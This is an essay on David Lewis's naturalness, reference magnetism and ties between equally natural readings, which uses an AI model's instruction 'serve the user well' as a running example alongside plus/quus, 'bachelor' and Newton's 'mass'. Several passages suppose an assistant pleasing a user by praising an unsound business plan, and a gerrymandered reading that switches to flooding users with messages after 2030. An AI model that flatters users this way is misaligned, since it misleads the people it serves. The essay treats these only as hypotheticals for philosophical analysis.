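# When two readings of an instruction are equally natural: the limits of naturalness

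## What is naturalness, and which readings of an instruction does it rule out?

Since the 1980s, philosophers have used "naturalness" to mean the degree to which a property marks a real similarity among the things that have it. Being green, for example, is fairly natural, and much more so than being green before 2030 and blue after. The notion comes mostly from the philosopher David Lewis, and one of its best-known uses is to explain what words mean. Reference magnetism is the view that, other things being equal, a word refers to the more natural of the things it could refer to. This view matters for instructions because people never spell out everything they mean by an instruction, so whoever carries it out has to choose one of the many meanings that fit.

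Suppose a company tells its AI assistant to "serve the user well". A reading of this instruction is one possible meaning, which determines what counts as carrying it out. On the satisfaction reading, the assistant serves users well when they approve of what it did, at the time or soon after. On the welfare reading, it serves them well when it improves their lives, whatever they say at the time. On the 2030 reading, the assistant aims to satisfy users until 2030 and after that to send as many messages as possible.

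Nobody would take the 2030 reading seriously, but it is hard to say why. The company has said nothing about 2030, and every exchange it has praised or criticised so far took place before then. The 2030 reading and the satisfaction reading imply the same judgement of all those exchanges. Philosophers call a reading like the 2030 one "gerrymandered", because it joins unrelated cases by an arbitrary condition, or "gruesome", after the invented colour word "grue".

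### Why past use fits too many meanings

Nelson Goodman introduced the colour word "grue" in the 1950s. In *Crash Course on Naturalness*, Sider (2024) counts a thing as grue if it is green and first observed before the year 3000, or if it is blue and not observed before then. Other versions leave out the observer and count a thing as grue if it is green up to some date and blue from then on. Either way, as long as the date is in the future, speakers have so far applied "green" to things that are also grue, so we can't tell from how they have used the word which of the two properties they meant.

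Saul Kripke raised the same problem for arithmetic in a 1982 book on Wittgenstein. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes someone who has never dealt with numbers larger than 57, works out 68 + 57, and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant a different function, quus, which gives the same result as plus when both numbers are lower than 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, the answer that fits the person's past usage is 5. The sceptic grants that the person remembers everything and reasons faultlessly, and asks only what fact makes it true that the person meant plus.

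None of the obvious facts about a person settles whether they meant plus or quus. Their past answers agree with both functions. Any general rule they learnt at school consists of more words or symbols, which the sceptic can also reinterpret. Their dispositions to answer don't cover numbers too large for any human brain to add, so the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. People are also disposed to make mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry will answer 28 to 19 + 19, and if dispositions determined meaning, that answer would be correct.

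The company with the assistant is in the same position. If it adds a sentence saying that the instruction keeps the same meaning on every date, the sceptic can read "the same meaning" in a way that allows a switch from satisfaction to message-counting in 2030.

Considering what the person who gave the instruction wanted does not help either, if behaviour is the only evidence. Lewis (1983) argues for this in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. He describes a person's mind by two functions over possible worlds: C, which gives each world's probability, and V, which gives its desirability. The pair fits the person if, after any course of evidence, what the person does has at least as high an expected desirability as any alternative. If worlds are grouped so that the person's evidence and behaviour are the same throughout each group, fit depends only on each group's total probability and the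 expected desirability within it. Exchanging both the C and V values of any two worlds in the same group therefore leaves the fit unchanged.

Suppose the instruction's author will never learn what the assistant does after 2030. Worlds where it goes on satisfying users and worlds where it floods them with messages can then fall in one group. Swapping the values of these worlds turns an author who wants the first outcome into one who wants the second, without changing anything the author does. Lewis took this to show that fit alone leaves the content of thought radically indeterminate, so that there would be no fact about which of many wildly different interpretations is right.

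### Fit and eligibility

If any class of things counts as a property, however miscellaneous, then any two things share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, so sharing a property doesn't show that they resemble each other. Lewis's solution is to distinguish a small elite, the natural properties. Sharing these does make things resemble each other, and they bear on what things can cause. A few, such as mass and charge, are usually taken to be perfectly natural, and Lewis expected physics to find them. The rest are natural to some lower degree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* gives the examples that being electrically charged is more natural than being electrically charged and not part of a fish, and that plus is more natural than quus. Those who use the notion regard such differences as objective, so they hold that being charged would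 still be the more natural of the first pair if intelligent life had never existed.

The account of meaning starts with data about usage. Williams (2011), in *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility*, describes two ways of collecting them. One can pair sentences with the circumstances in which speakers conventionally utter them or, more crudely, pair the sentences speakers accept with "true" and those they reject with "false". For "serve the user well", the data would include the cases that speakers call good or bad service. Each candidate interpretation assigns a meaning to every word of the language. It has good fit if it matches the data, and high eligibility if the meanings it assigns are natural. Williams suggests scoring an interpretation's eligibility by adding up the naturalness scores of all the words. The correct interpretation is the one with the best balance of fit and eligibility.

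Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, defended this scheme against an argument by Hilary Putnam. Putnam had pointed out that, given a consistent theory and a world with enough things in it, one can always assign things to the theory's words so that every sentence comes out true. If a correct interpretation only had to make our beliefs true, our best theory of the world could hardly be false. Lewis thought this absurd and concluded that something else must constrain reference. Putnam had anticipated this, arguing that any statement of a further constraint is just more theory, whose words can be reinterpreted like the rest. Lewis replied that an interpretation has to conform to the constraint itself, which is much harder than making a statement of the constraint come true. This reply also deals with the company's regress. If Lewis is right, the company would gain nothing by writing "read this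 naturally" into its instruction, because eligibility affects what the words mean whether or not anybody mentions it.

How does one tell which of two properties is more natural? Lewis proposed to measure the length of definitions: one property is more natural than another if it has a shorter and less complex definition in terms of the perfectly natural ones. As a toy version, Williams suggests counting the logical connectives in the shortest definition. Write S for satisfying the user, M for sending many messages and D for "before 2030". The 2030 reading then comes out as

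(D and S) or (not D and M),

which has four connectives besides those hidden inside D, S and M. If ℓ stands for the number of connectives in a property's shortest definition, and if no shortcut exists, then

ℓ(2030 reading) = ℓ(S) + ℓ(M) + 2ℓ(D) + 4.

Nobody knows how to define satisfaction in the vocabulary of physics, so nobody can calculate ℓ(S). We can still make the comparison, because whatever ℓ(S) is, the value for the 2030 reading is at least ℓ(S) + 4.

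However, the count depends on the vocabulary. Suppose "sert" is a single word for the 2030 reading, and "mert" means sending many messages until 2030 and satisfying the user afterwards. In a language with these two words as its basic terms, the 2030 reading needs no connectives, while satisfying the user has to be defined as sert before 2030 and mert from then on. Lewis's measure avoids this reversal only because he requires definitions to be in a language whose basic words, apart from logical vocabulary, stand only for perfectly natural properties. His measure therefore assumes an objective distinction between perfectly natural properties and the rest, and uses definition length only to rank the rest by naturalness.

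The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Sider objected to that extension in 1995, on the grounds that everyday properties such as green may have only infinite definitions in perfectly natural terms. Grue would also have only infinite definitions, so the two would count as equally natural, which defeats the purpose of ranking properties by naturalness. Philosophers have nonetheless kept definition length as a rough guide. The guide seems safe enough when one reading is just a simpler reading with a date and a second aim added. It is far less clear how to apply it when neither reading contains the other, and the next section discusses how to measure a tie between two such readings.

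Lewis applied the same thinking to Kripke's sceptic. Quadding (computing quus) is less natural than adding, "worse by a disjunction", though adding is not perfectly natural and quadding is not perfectly unnatural. This small difference is enough, because nothing in the person's usage or mind favours quus. Kripke's sceptic had demanded some positive fact in favour of plus, but on Lewis's account none is needed, because the more eligible candidate is correct by default when the evidence favours neither. His principles for interpreting desires work the same way. Other things equal, we should interpret a person as wanting a long life, rather than as wanting a long life unless they were born on a Monday, and in that case a life lasting an even number of weeks.

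The preference for natural readings is a default that usage can overturn. Lewis insisted that a person could intend to quadd, for instance by explicitly deciding to take it up tomorrow to tease philosophers. Similarly, the company could write that from 2030 the assistant should maximise messages. The 2030 reading would then fit much better than the satisfaction reading, and its poor eligibility would no longer rule it out. Naturalness rules out a gerrymandered reading only when nothing in the usage calls for it.

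Naturalness is also not needed where usage has already ruled out a reading. A reading on which the assistant should satisfy users on weekdays and maximise messages at weekends is as gerrymandered as the 2030 reading, but a few hundred weekends of ordinary praise and complaint count against it. Naturalness is needed when a reading depends on an arbitrary condition that nobody has yet had a chance to test.

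### How strong the pull is

Philosophers have meant quite different strengths of attraction by "reference magnet". Williams defines the term without mentioning naturalness. Suppose two interpretations explain usage equally well and differ only in whether they assign *a* or *b* to a single word. If the word in fact refers to *a*, and *a* is likewise the referent in all similar cases, then *a* is reference-magnetic. Identifying the magnets with the natural properties is a further, substantial claim.

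Williams (2010), in *Reference magnetism and the reduction of reference*, asks why the fact that a property is fundamental would make people's words more likely to refer to it, when the speakers may know nothing of fundamental properties. A blunt reply is that this theory of reference gives the right results, which is reason enough to believe it. Williams's 2011 paper gives a more satisfying reply. Lewis had held since the 1970s that the right account of a language is the best theory of how its speakers use it, and simplicity is part of what makes any theory good. If we judge simplicity in the language of perfectly natural properties, a theory of meaning that assigns natural properties to words is usually simpler. On this interpretation, the preference for green over grue is an instance of the preference for simpler theories that scientists follow everywhere, and it doesn't depend on any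 special attraction between words and things.

Wolfgang Schwarz's 2004 blog post *Reference Magnetism* distinguishes three strengths of the doctrine. On weak magnetism, a word refers to the most natural of the candidates that usage leaves open. On intermediate magnetism, a word refers to whatever best balances naturalness and fit with usage, so a candidate that fits somewhat worse can still be the referent if it is natural enough. Lewis's trade-off has this form. On strong magnetism, naturalness always takes priority, and usage decides only among equally natural candidates.

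The strong version is hard to believe. Schwarz observes that if red were the most magnetic colour, every colour word would mean red, yet people would still use "that book is blue" to tell each other that a book is blue. It is hard to see what could make their words mean something else. The intermediate version faces a milder form of this worry whenever it overrides how speakers plainly use a word. Schwarz also notes that the usual argument for magnetism, that usage does not fully determine meaning and so something else must, supports the weak version at most.

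Weak, intermediate and strong magnetism all favor the satisfaction reading over the 2030 reading, which fits past usage no better and is less natural. The three versions would give different results if one reading fit usage slightly better and its rival were somewhat more natural. Weak magnetism would then favor the first reading and strong magnetism the second. The intermediate version would require weighing fit against naturalness, and Lewis admitted that the weighting was vague.

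Philosophers disagree about whether Lewis gave naturalness so large a role. In *Against magnetism*, Schwarz (2014) finds no evidence that Lewis endorsed the magnetic theory of words. An earlier draft, *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness* (2006), argues that for Lewis the conventions of speakers fix what sentences mean, and naturalness affects meaning mostly through the beliefs and desires behind those conventions. In *Lewis on magnetism*, Schwarz concedes that a footnote Lewis published in 1993 is evidence against this interpretation.

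The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects objections to Lewis's reply to Kripke. Paul Boghossian sees no single notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Others object that naturalness might select plus without showing why the speaker *ought* to answer 125. Lewis's reply also has difficulty with self-knowledge, since people usually know what they mean without consulting facts about which properties are natural.

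These critics dispute the explanation, but none of them thinks that anyone means quus. James Shaw, who wants to do without Lewis's metaphysics, still holds that people mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way, in the everyday sense of those words, to continue what they have done so far. That standard also rules out the 2030 reading. We can be more confident that this reading is ruled out than we can be in any one theory of why.

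None of this separates the satisfaction reading from the welfare reading. Neither contains a date or a switch from one aim to another. Users who approve of what an assistant did have something in common, and so do users whose lives go better because of it. Ordinary usage does not obviously help, because satisfaction and welfare usually go together. A user who asks for a train time and gets the right one is both pleased and better off. But the two can differ, for example when a user hopes to hear that a business plan is sound and it is not. On the satisfaction reading, the assistant may do best to praise the plan, while on the welfare reading it should probably warn the user. A later section covers what people actually say and want in such cases.

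In a 1988 letter, which Schwarz quotes, Lewis wrote that once the "over gruesome" interpretations were ruled out, "I would hope that fit can do the rest of the job". Sometimes it may, but when two readings do equally well on both fit and naturalness, Lewis's scheme has no further way to choose between them. He accepted that such ties occur. His example in *Putnam's Paradox* is a detective who introduces the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain crimes. If two people match the detective's description equally well and nobody matches it better, the name refers equally to both.

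## When are two readings equally natural?

The satisfaction reading and the welfare reading both seem sensible, but one may still be more natural than the other. A toy model shows what it would involve for them to be equally natural.

### A toy score

The following formula turns Lewis's balance of fit and eligibility into arithmetic. It is only an illustration, and all the numbers used with it are invented.

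score = fit − λ × definition length

Fit is now a number. Definition length is still the number of connectives in the shortest definition, so a longer definition means a less natural reading. The positive number λ (lambda) is the amount of fit that one extra connective cancels out.

Suppose that all three readings of "serve the user well" have a fit of 10, because they agree about every exchange the company has praised or criticised so far. Suppose also that satisfaction and welfare each take 4 connectives to define. If the date adds no length, the 2030 reading has a length of 9: 4 connectives to define satisfaction, 4 to join the parts together, and 1 to define what counts as sending many messages.

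| Reading | Fit | Length | Score | λ = 0.1 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4λ | 9.6 | 6 | 2 |
| Welfare | 10 | 4 | 10 − 4λ | 9.6 | 6 | 2 |
| 2030 | 10 | 9 | 10 − 9λ | 9.1 | 1 | −8 |

The 2030 reading always scores 5λ less than the other two, so giving naturalness any weight at all rules it out. This helps Lewis, who left the weighting vague, because we can exclude the reading without knowing λ.

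But no value of λ separates satisfaction from welfare. The difference between their scores is

(10 − 4λ) − (10 − 4λ) = 0,

and λ cancels. One might have hoped that giving naturalness more weight would eventually settle the matter, but a larger λ just lowers both scores by the same amount.

### Exact ties, near-ties and incomparability

In an exact tie, the two readings have the same fit and the same length, as satisfaction and welfare do in the table. In a near-tie, they differ slightly in fit, length or both. Suppose the welfare reading keeps its fit of 10 and length of 4, while the satisfaction reading has a fit of 9.8 and a length of 3. The satisfaction reading wins if λ is greater than 0.2 and loses if λ is smaller. If the facts about meaning only narrow λ to between 0.1 and 0.5, they don't determine which reading wins.

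Two readings can be exactly or nearly tied only if we can place them on one scale, and perhaps we can't. Satisfaction might resemble the properties that psychologists study, while welfare might mark a quite different kind of similarity, with no common measure of how real the two similarities are. The readings would then be incomparable rather than equal. Making one of two equal readings slightly more natural should make it win, but if the readings are incomparable, we may still be unable to rank them after such a change.

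Two properties can be incomparable in naturalness only if naturalness is a partial ordering, which leaves some pairs unranked. In a total ordering, either one property is more natural than the other or they are equally natural. Williams points out that Lewis's proposal does not settle which kind of ordering naturalness is, or whether its degrees are numbers that it makes sense to add. He explicitly assumes whole-number lengths, which give a total ordering and allow addition.

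The assumption is reasonable if we measure naturalness by counting connectives. It is much less reasonable if we give up on definitions and treat "more natural than" as a basic relation, an option Williams considers because nobody knows how to define everyday things like shoes and string in terms of microphysics. We would then know that green is more natural than grue, and perhaps that biological kinds are more natural than artefact kinds, but we'd have no numbers to put into the formula. Nothing would guarantee that satisfaction and welfare can be compared in naturalness.

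Even a complete ranking of properties might not give a ranking of interpretations, because an interpretation assigns meanings to many words at once. Williams imagines a language whose only predicates are "rock", "tree" and "human", and three interpretations of it, A, B and C. For "rock", A assigns the most natural property, B the next and C the least natural. For "tree" the order is B, C, A, and for "human" it is C, A, B. Compared word by word, A beats B on two words out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. The same kind of cycle can arise when three voters rank three candidates, and it leaves no interpretation on top. If we have lengths that we can add up, we can compare totals instead, and either one interpretation has the lowest total or several tie for it. Without such lengths, an instruction of several words could have three readings that each lose to another.

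### Can one connective decide?

A defender of naturalness could accept all this and reply that exact ties hardly ever happen. The lengths of 4 in the table are unrealistically small. Lewis thought that long chains of definition connect the properties of physics to moderately natural classes such as cats, pencils and puddles, and satisfaction and welfare are surely no closer to physics than cats are. If their definitions run to many thousands of connectives, it would be a remarkable coincidence for both to have exactly the same number. One will be shorter, and if both readings fit equally well, the shorter one scores better for every positive λ. On this view, one reading is nearly always more natural, even if we can't find out which.

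This objection is serious because appealing to the vagueness of λ does not answer it. That vagueness matters only when one reading fits better and the other is more natural. Suppose the welfare and satisfaction readings fit equally well, but the welfare reading takes 80,000 connectives and the satisfaction reading takes 80,001. The formula then implies that the company's instruction is about welfare, as definitely as it excludes the 2030 reading.

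The trouble is that so small a difference may depend on how we count. Take two made-up properties, "P or Q" and "P and Q and R", where P, Q and R are basic. Counting "and", "or" and "not" as one connective each, the lengths are 1 and 2, so "P or Q" is more natural. But the basic logical vocabulary that Williams suggests for Lewis includes "and" and "not" and does not list "or". In a language without "or", we have to write "P or Q" as

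not (not P and not Q),

which has 4 connectives. The other property still has 2, and is now the more natural one. Nothing about the two properties has changed. It is hard to believe that what a company told its assistant to do depends on whether "or" is a basic word of the ideal language.

The 2030 reading falls further behind the other reading in the language without "or", where its definition needs 7 connectives instead of 4. It will be behind on any count that goes up when a date and a second aim are added to an otherwise unchanged definition. Only a strange choice of basic words, such as "sert" and "mert" in the previous section, would change that.

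The choice of basic words can matter even when none of them is strange. Lewis looked for the perfectly natural properties in physics, but Williams also discusses the view that geology, biology and ecology have their own, and he wonders whether psychology would then have them too. If approval were one, the satisfaction reading would have a very short definition, and the welfare reading probably a longer one. If some property of being good for a person were basic instead, the welfare reading would probably have the shorter definition. Williams also considers plain English as a base, mainly to criticise it. English happens to have single words for both satisfaction and welfare, so the two readings would tie with a length of zero. He objects that choosing English over French or Mandarin is arbitrary and gives wrong results. If French speakers apply "vert" to slightly bluer shades than English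 speakers call "green", an account that favours properties with English names would wrongly favour reading "vert" as green.

A defender can insist that there is one correct base and one correct way of counting, even if we'll never know them. This is consistent, but it makes meaning depend on something that plays no part in how anyone uses or understands the instruction. It also fits badly with the best explanation of why naturalness matters, that the right theory of a language is simple. When we prefer simpler theories in science, we don't usually choose between them over one symbol in 80,000. Lewis's own examples involve bigger differences. He ranks silver things as a better class than metal things, followed by green things and then grue things.

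It seems more sensible to call one reading more natural than another only if it ranks higher on every reasonable base and way of counting. Satisfaction and welfare would then count as tied for practical purposes if reasonable measures rank them differently, even though each measure alone might favour one of them. A drawback is that "reasonable" is vague and somebody has to explain why "sert" doesn't belong in a reasonable base, but Lewis's theory requires that explanation anyway.

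Pruss (2014), in *Reference magnetism and anti-reductionism*, reaches a similar conclusion from the length of the definitions. He argues that if physics supplies the only basic vocabulary, words like "conscious", "intention" and "wrong" will have extremely complex definitions, each with many variants that fit our usage about as well and are about as complex. Asked in the comments why we should expect this, he suggested taking a clause that hardly ever matters in practice and adding a very simple fundamental truth to it with "and". The new definition fits about as well and is only a tiny fraction more complex. This method works against anyone who thinks such tiny differences shouldn't matter, but it produces only longer variants, so a defender who counts every connective can reject them all.

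### Is the pull too weak to matter?

Another objection to magnetism is that, even if some properties are objectively more natural than others, the supposed effect of naturalness on reference is arbitrarily weak, and the best explanation for this is that there is no effect.

The toy score makes the objection easier to see. Suppose that usage favours a less natural candidate by a small amount of fit, d, and that its rival's definition is n connectives shorter. The formula makes the rival the referent whenever λ is greater than d/n. If we think the word means what usage favours, λ can be at most d/n. If this still seems right however small d is, then λ must be zero, because d/n can be made smaller than any positive number.

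When λ is zero, satisfaction and welfare still tie, but the 2030 reading ties with them because all three have a fit of 10. Anyone who accepts the objection therefore needs another way to exclude the 2030 reading. A defender of magnetism can also retreat to the weak version that Schwarz describes. This version, which no positive λ can represent, ranks readings by fit and uses naturalness only to break ties.

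Weak magnetism explains why naturalness never seems to outweigh usage, and it still rules out the 2030 reading. The objection therefore does more damage to Lewis's trade-off than to the weak version. But the weak version has trouble with small differences. A difference of one connective decides between two readings that fit equally well, but even a million connectives make no difference if one reading fits slightly better. The weak version also doesn't help us choose between satisfaction and welfare if those two are equally natural.

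### "Is the pope a bachelor?"

In his 2011 book *Writing the Book of the World*, Ted Sider proposed a test for questions whose answers depend on a choice between equally natural meanings. Knoll (2021), in *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited*, explains it with the question "Is the pope a bachelor?" Two candidate meanings of "bachelor" are "unmarried adult man" and "unmarried adult man who is eligible for marriage". Both roughly match how English speakers use the word. The meaning "fool" does not, so it is not a candidate. The pope is a bachelor only on the first meaning, because his office prevents him from marrying. If neither meaning is more natural than the other, and no other candidate is more natural than both, Sider calls the question nonsubstantive. "Was Kant a bachelor?" is substantive, because the answer is yes on both meanings.

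The example works only if we ignore small differences in length. The second meaning is the first with a condition added, so it would be less natural on a strict count of connectives, and the question about the pope would then be substantive. Knoll still takes the two meanings to pick out equally natural groups of men. Most people would probably agree, which is some evidence that ordinary judgements of equal naturalness do not follow the strict count.

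The same test applies to whether an assistant served a user well, which can mean that it satisfied the user or that it promoted their welfare. If the assistant gave the right train time, the answer is yes on both readings. If it pleased the user by praising a bad business plan, the answer is yes on the satisfaction reading and no on the welfare reading. If the two readings are equally natural, and no more natural reading fits how people use the phrase, the question about the business plan is nonsubstantive.

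A nonsubstantive question can still have a right answer. Sider distinguishes a lack of substantivity from indeterminacy, and Knoll stresses that each can occur without the other. Suppose English speakers had firmly settled that a man who cannot marry is not a bachelor. The word would then have a determinate meaning, and the pope would definitely not be a bachelor. Whether he is one would still be a nonsubstantive question, because a community much like ours could have used the word for all unmarried men without classifying the world any worse. Conversely, "Was Kant a bachelor?" would still be substantive even if "bachelor" were indeterminate between the two meanings.

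A tie between two readings requires equal fit with usage as well as equal naturalness. If the company adds that serving users well means improving their lives, the welfare reading fits better and is the better reading, even though the satisfaction reading is no less natural than before. A tie makes a question nonsubstantive whenever the two readings give different answers to it and no better reading is available. But a question can be nonsubstantive without a tie, because Sider's candidates only have to match usage roughly, or match the usage of a community like ours.

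Knoll wants a version of the test that philosophers can accept without believing in Lewis's natural properties. On her version, a yes-or-no question is nonsubstantive in a context if it contains an expression with at least two equally good meaning options, and the answer is yes on one and no on the other. A meaning option is good if it satisfies whatever the correct criteria are for being the word's meaning. These might concern naturalness, causal connections between words and things, or speakers' intentions. Knoll notes that if the correct criteria always single out one meaning, no question is nonsubstantive. So two readings of the assistant's instruction might be equally natural without being equally good. If the company's intentions help to fix the meaning, and the company had welfare in mind, the instruction could be about welfare even though neither reading is more natural.

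Knoll also separates nonsubstantive questions from disputes in which people merely talk past each other. In her example, Anna says that one billion is 10⁶ and Ben denies it, but Anna has confused the English words "billion" and "million". They agree about all the mathematics, so once they notice the confusion, they have nothing left to argue about. Two managers at the company might likewise discover that one has been using "serve well" to mean satisfaction and the other to mean welfare. They could then agree that the flattered user was satisfied and no better off, but they'd still have to tell the assistant what to do the next time somebody brings it a bad plan.

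Nonsubstantive questions can have practical consequences, though they tend to strike people as trivial. Knoll describes a feeling that they are only about words, that the answer doesn't matter, and that they aren't worth our time. That seems right when people idly discuss whether the pope is a bachelor. But suppose a charity's founding document promises a pension to every elderly bachelor in the parish, and a retired priest applies. Although both meanings of "bachelor" are equally natural, the trustee has to pay him or turn him away, and the priest's income depends on that decision.

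The choice between the two meanings is trivial if we only want to describe the world, because we can choose either one, say which we have chosen, and lose nothing. But a question that is nonsubstantive in Sider's sense can still matter a great deal to the people its answer affects. The trustee could describe the priest completely without using the word "bachelor", and would still have to decide about the money. Similarly, the company can describe the flattered user completely by saying that the user was pleased and then lost money on the plan, but the assistant must still either warn the user or not.

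### Going on in the same way

Some philosophers want to exclude gerrymandered readings without a theory of natural properties, and their approach might also deal with ties. Shaw (2024), in *Wittgensteinean notions of uniformity and Kripkensteinean skepticism*, argues that Lewis's appeal to metaphysically special properties is unnecessary and even counterproductive, and relies instead on ordinary notions such as regularity, constancy and sameness.

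In *Nordic Wittgenstein Review Symposium on James R. Shaw's Wittgenstein on Rules* (Bangu, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), Alexander Miller discusses how this works for plus and quus. He starts from a core of sums with numbers below 57 that a speaker has already answered. Continuing that core with 57 + 56 = 113 and 68 + 57 = 125 is more regular and uniform than answering 5 each time, and according to Shaw, that is why the speaker means addition.

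Critics question whether uniformity can play this role. Oskari Kuusela, another contributor, objects that for Wittgenstein what counts as doing the same depends on the rule one is following. A pupil who is told to keep adding 2 and writes 1000, 1004, 1008 may sincerely insist that he is going on in the same way. Tana (2024), in *Claudine Verheggen (ed.), Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, asks what determines which continuation is the most uniform, if natural properties do not. Shaw replies in the symposium that such a judgement compares a finite series with an infinite one and is more like elementary mathematics than a contingent claim. On this view, asking for a justification is a bit like granting that 2 + 2 is 4 and then asking for a justification.

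Shaw's reply is convincing for addition, since even the sceptic can see that the continuation with all the fives is less regular. It helps less when both continuations are regular. Suppose somebody writes 1, 2, 4 and asks us to go on in the same way. We could keep doubling and write 8 and 16, or add 1, then 2, then 3, then 4, and write 7 and 11. Neither continuation changes course at an arbitrary point. It is hard to claim that either is more uniform, though one may seem more obvious, and we certainly can't claim it with the confidence we have about 2 + 2.

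The company's instruction has the same structure. Its core consists of exchanges that left users both pleased and better off, so the assistant can continue uniformly either by pleasing users or by making their lives better. The 2030 reading, with its sudden change of aim, is less uniform than either. Uniformity therefore gives the same results as naturalness here. It excludes the gerrymandered reading but does not clearly favour either satisfaction or welfare. Shaw's approach avoids the problem of the single connective because ordinary judgements of sameness are far too coarse to register one, but that coarseness probably also means it allows more ties than Lewis's approach does.

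Another of Shaw's examples looks like a tie only because the speaker has forgotten what they meant. A person with complete amnesia learns that yesterday they said they wanted to go to the "bank", which could mean a financial institution or the edge of a river. Even a full record of how they have used the word wouldn't settle which they meant, because it would contain both established usages. Shaw says that they need to recover their memories or look for evidence as an outsider would, for instance about their past dispositions. He sees no reason for scepticism here, since there was a fact about what the person meant.

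The company may be worse off than the amnesiac, because it may have no forgotten intention to recover. It has a single usage of "serve the user well", built up from cases in which satisfaction and welfare went together, and perhaps nobody who wrote the instruction ever considered what should happen when the two conflict. If someone did, the instruction is more like the remark about the bank, and the right thing to do is ask that person.

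### Radical and moderate indeterminacy

A defender of Lewis can say that none of this counts against him, because he never claimed that naturalness would break every tie. He wanted to rule out the radical indeterminacy that Putnam's argument threatened, in which words could refer to almost anything. If naturalness does that, it serves his purpose, even if it leaves a few hard choices between similar meanings.

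*Putnam's Paradox* supports this reply. Lewis describes moderate indeterminacy as a case in which the rival interpretations have much in common, and he borrows Hartry Field's example of Newton's word "mass". He says we can't deny that such cases exist. Later he predicts that there will be more of them because the trade-off between fit and eligibility is vague, and adds that "the sensible realist won't demand perfect determinacy". In a footnote he admits that he doesn't know how much indeterminacy will be left. He mentions W. V. Quine's suggestion that a word we translate as "rabbit" might instead refer to brief stages of rabbits, or to rabbit parts that are still attached to the rabbit. These seemed to Lewis at most slightly less eligible than rabbits.

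Lewis's theory therefore survives a tie between satisfaction and welfare, but the tie may still be a problem for someone who has to carry out the instruction. Lewis distinguishes moderate from radical indeterminacy by how much the rival interpretations share, which is a poor guide to how much the choice between them matters. If someone asks for a rabbit and we aren't sure whether the word refers to rabbits or to attached rabbit parts, bringing a rabbit satisfies the request either way. Satisfaction and welfare also have much in common, since most of what pleases users is good for them. But if the user with the bad business plan wants only praise, no single response will do equally well on both readings.

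Brian Cutter drew a similar contrast in the discussion under Pruss's post. He pointed out that it would be a serious problem for any theory if "table" were so radically indeterminate that it might refer to hard-boiled eggs, but no problem if it were mildly indeterminate whether a tree stump with a picnic on it is a table. Pruss agreed about tables and explained that he had only the mild kind in mind, but he thought that even mild indeterminacy was a real problem for a word like "wrong". He was worried about a theory on which several properties are equally good candidates for what "wrong" means, because people use wrongness to decide what they must not do. "Serve the user well" is closer to "wrong" than to "table" in this respect, because the assistant uses it to decide what to do.

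## What happened when scientific words turned out to fit two real kinds?

Scientific words are a better test of naturalness than "serve the user well", since it isn't obvious that satisfaction and welfare are very natural properties. If any properties are natural, those that physicists and chemists study are, and scientists are more careful with their words than most people. Even so, some scientific words have turned out to fit two reasonably natural properties that nobody had told apart.

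### Newton's "mass"

The best-known example comes from Hartry Field's *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973). Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass times its velocity. He also believed that its mass is the same in every frame of reference, so that an observer on the ground and one on a moving train would agree about it. According to special relativity, no quantity has both of these features. Rest mass, written m, is the same in every frame, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the momentum. Multiplying relativistic mass, written M, by velocity does give the momentum, but M increases with the body's speed. The formula connecting the two is

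M = m / √(1 − v²/c²),

where v is the body's speed and c is the speed of light. For a body at rest, M equals m. At six tenths of the speed of light, M is 1.25 times m. At 30 kilometres a second, roughly the speed at which the earth orbits the sun, M exceeds m by about five parts in a billion. Nobody in Newton's time could have noticed.

Newton's word "mass" could be read as referring to rest mass or to relativistic mass, and it seems arbitrary to choose one. It also seems wrong to say that the word referred to nothing, because then Newton never said anything true about how much mass a thing has. Field concluded that the word partially denoted both. A word partially denotes several things if its use fits each of them and nothing makes it stand for one rather than another. Michael Devitt, in the entry *Reference* (1998) of the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists this as a less sweeping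 kind of indeterminacy than Quine's or Kripke's, since it affects only some words and leaves only a few candidates.

Under Field's rule for such words, a sentence is true if it is true on every candidate, false if it is false on every candidate, and otherwise neither. The table applies the rule to Newton's two beliefs and to another sentence of Field's, which Yang (2021) quotes in *Do Kuhn's Cases of the Theory-Change from Newtonian to Einsteinian Physics Support …*.

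| Sentence | "Mass" as rest mass | "Mass" as relativistic mass | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body's mass is the same in every frame | True | False | Neither |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Neither |
| Both of the above | False | False | False |
| At low speeds, mass is almost exactly twice the kinetic energy divided by the speed squared | True | True | True |

Einstein could therefore show that Newton's theory was false even though there is no fact about which of the two beliefs was false. The rule also has the odd result that the sentence "one of the two beliefs is true" is true, since each reading makes a different one true.

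In a later paper, *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, Field gives an older example. Before Newton, people did not distinguish mass from weight, and they used "heavier than" almost only for things on the earth's surface, where more mass means more weight. A three-kilogram stone on the moon has more mass than a one-kilogram stone on earth but weighs only half as much. There is no fact about whether the stone on the moon is "heavier" in the sense those people gave the word. Newton in effect discovered that "heavier than" was indeterminate, and Einstein did the same for "more massive than". For all we know, future physicists will discover that words we consider precise are indeterminate too.

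Field finds it unbelievable that people before Newton referred to one of the two quantities but we'll never know which. There seems to be nothing left to learn in the case of "heavier than", whereas a question about the inside of a black hole may have a definite answer that nobody can ever learn.

### Was it rest mass all along?

Williams thinks Field makes a good case that usage was evenly balanced, but does not conclude that Newton's word was indeterminate. Physicists today generally use "mass" for rest mass, which they find more interesting because it doesn't depend on the frame of reference. When we say that Newton had theories about mass, we take him to have been talking about rest mass. So something other than usage must have settled what his word referred to, and on Lewis's account it was the greater naturalness of rest mass. McQueen (2015), in *Mass Additivity and A Priori Entailment*,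 also takes Newton's word to refer to rest mass, which is more like a fundamental property because it is the same in every frame.

If this is right, naturalness can choose between two sensible candidates as well as exclude silly ones. Even weak magnetism, which uses naturalness only to break ties in fit, would favour rest mass if usage really was balanced.

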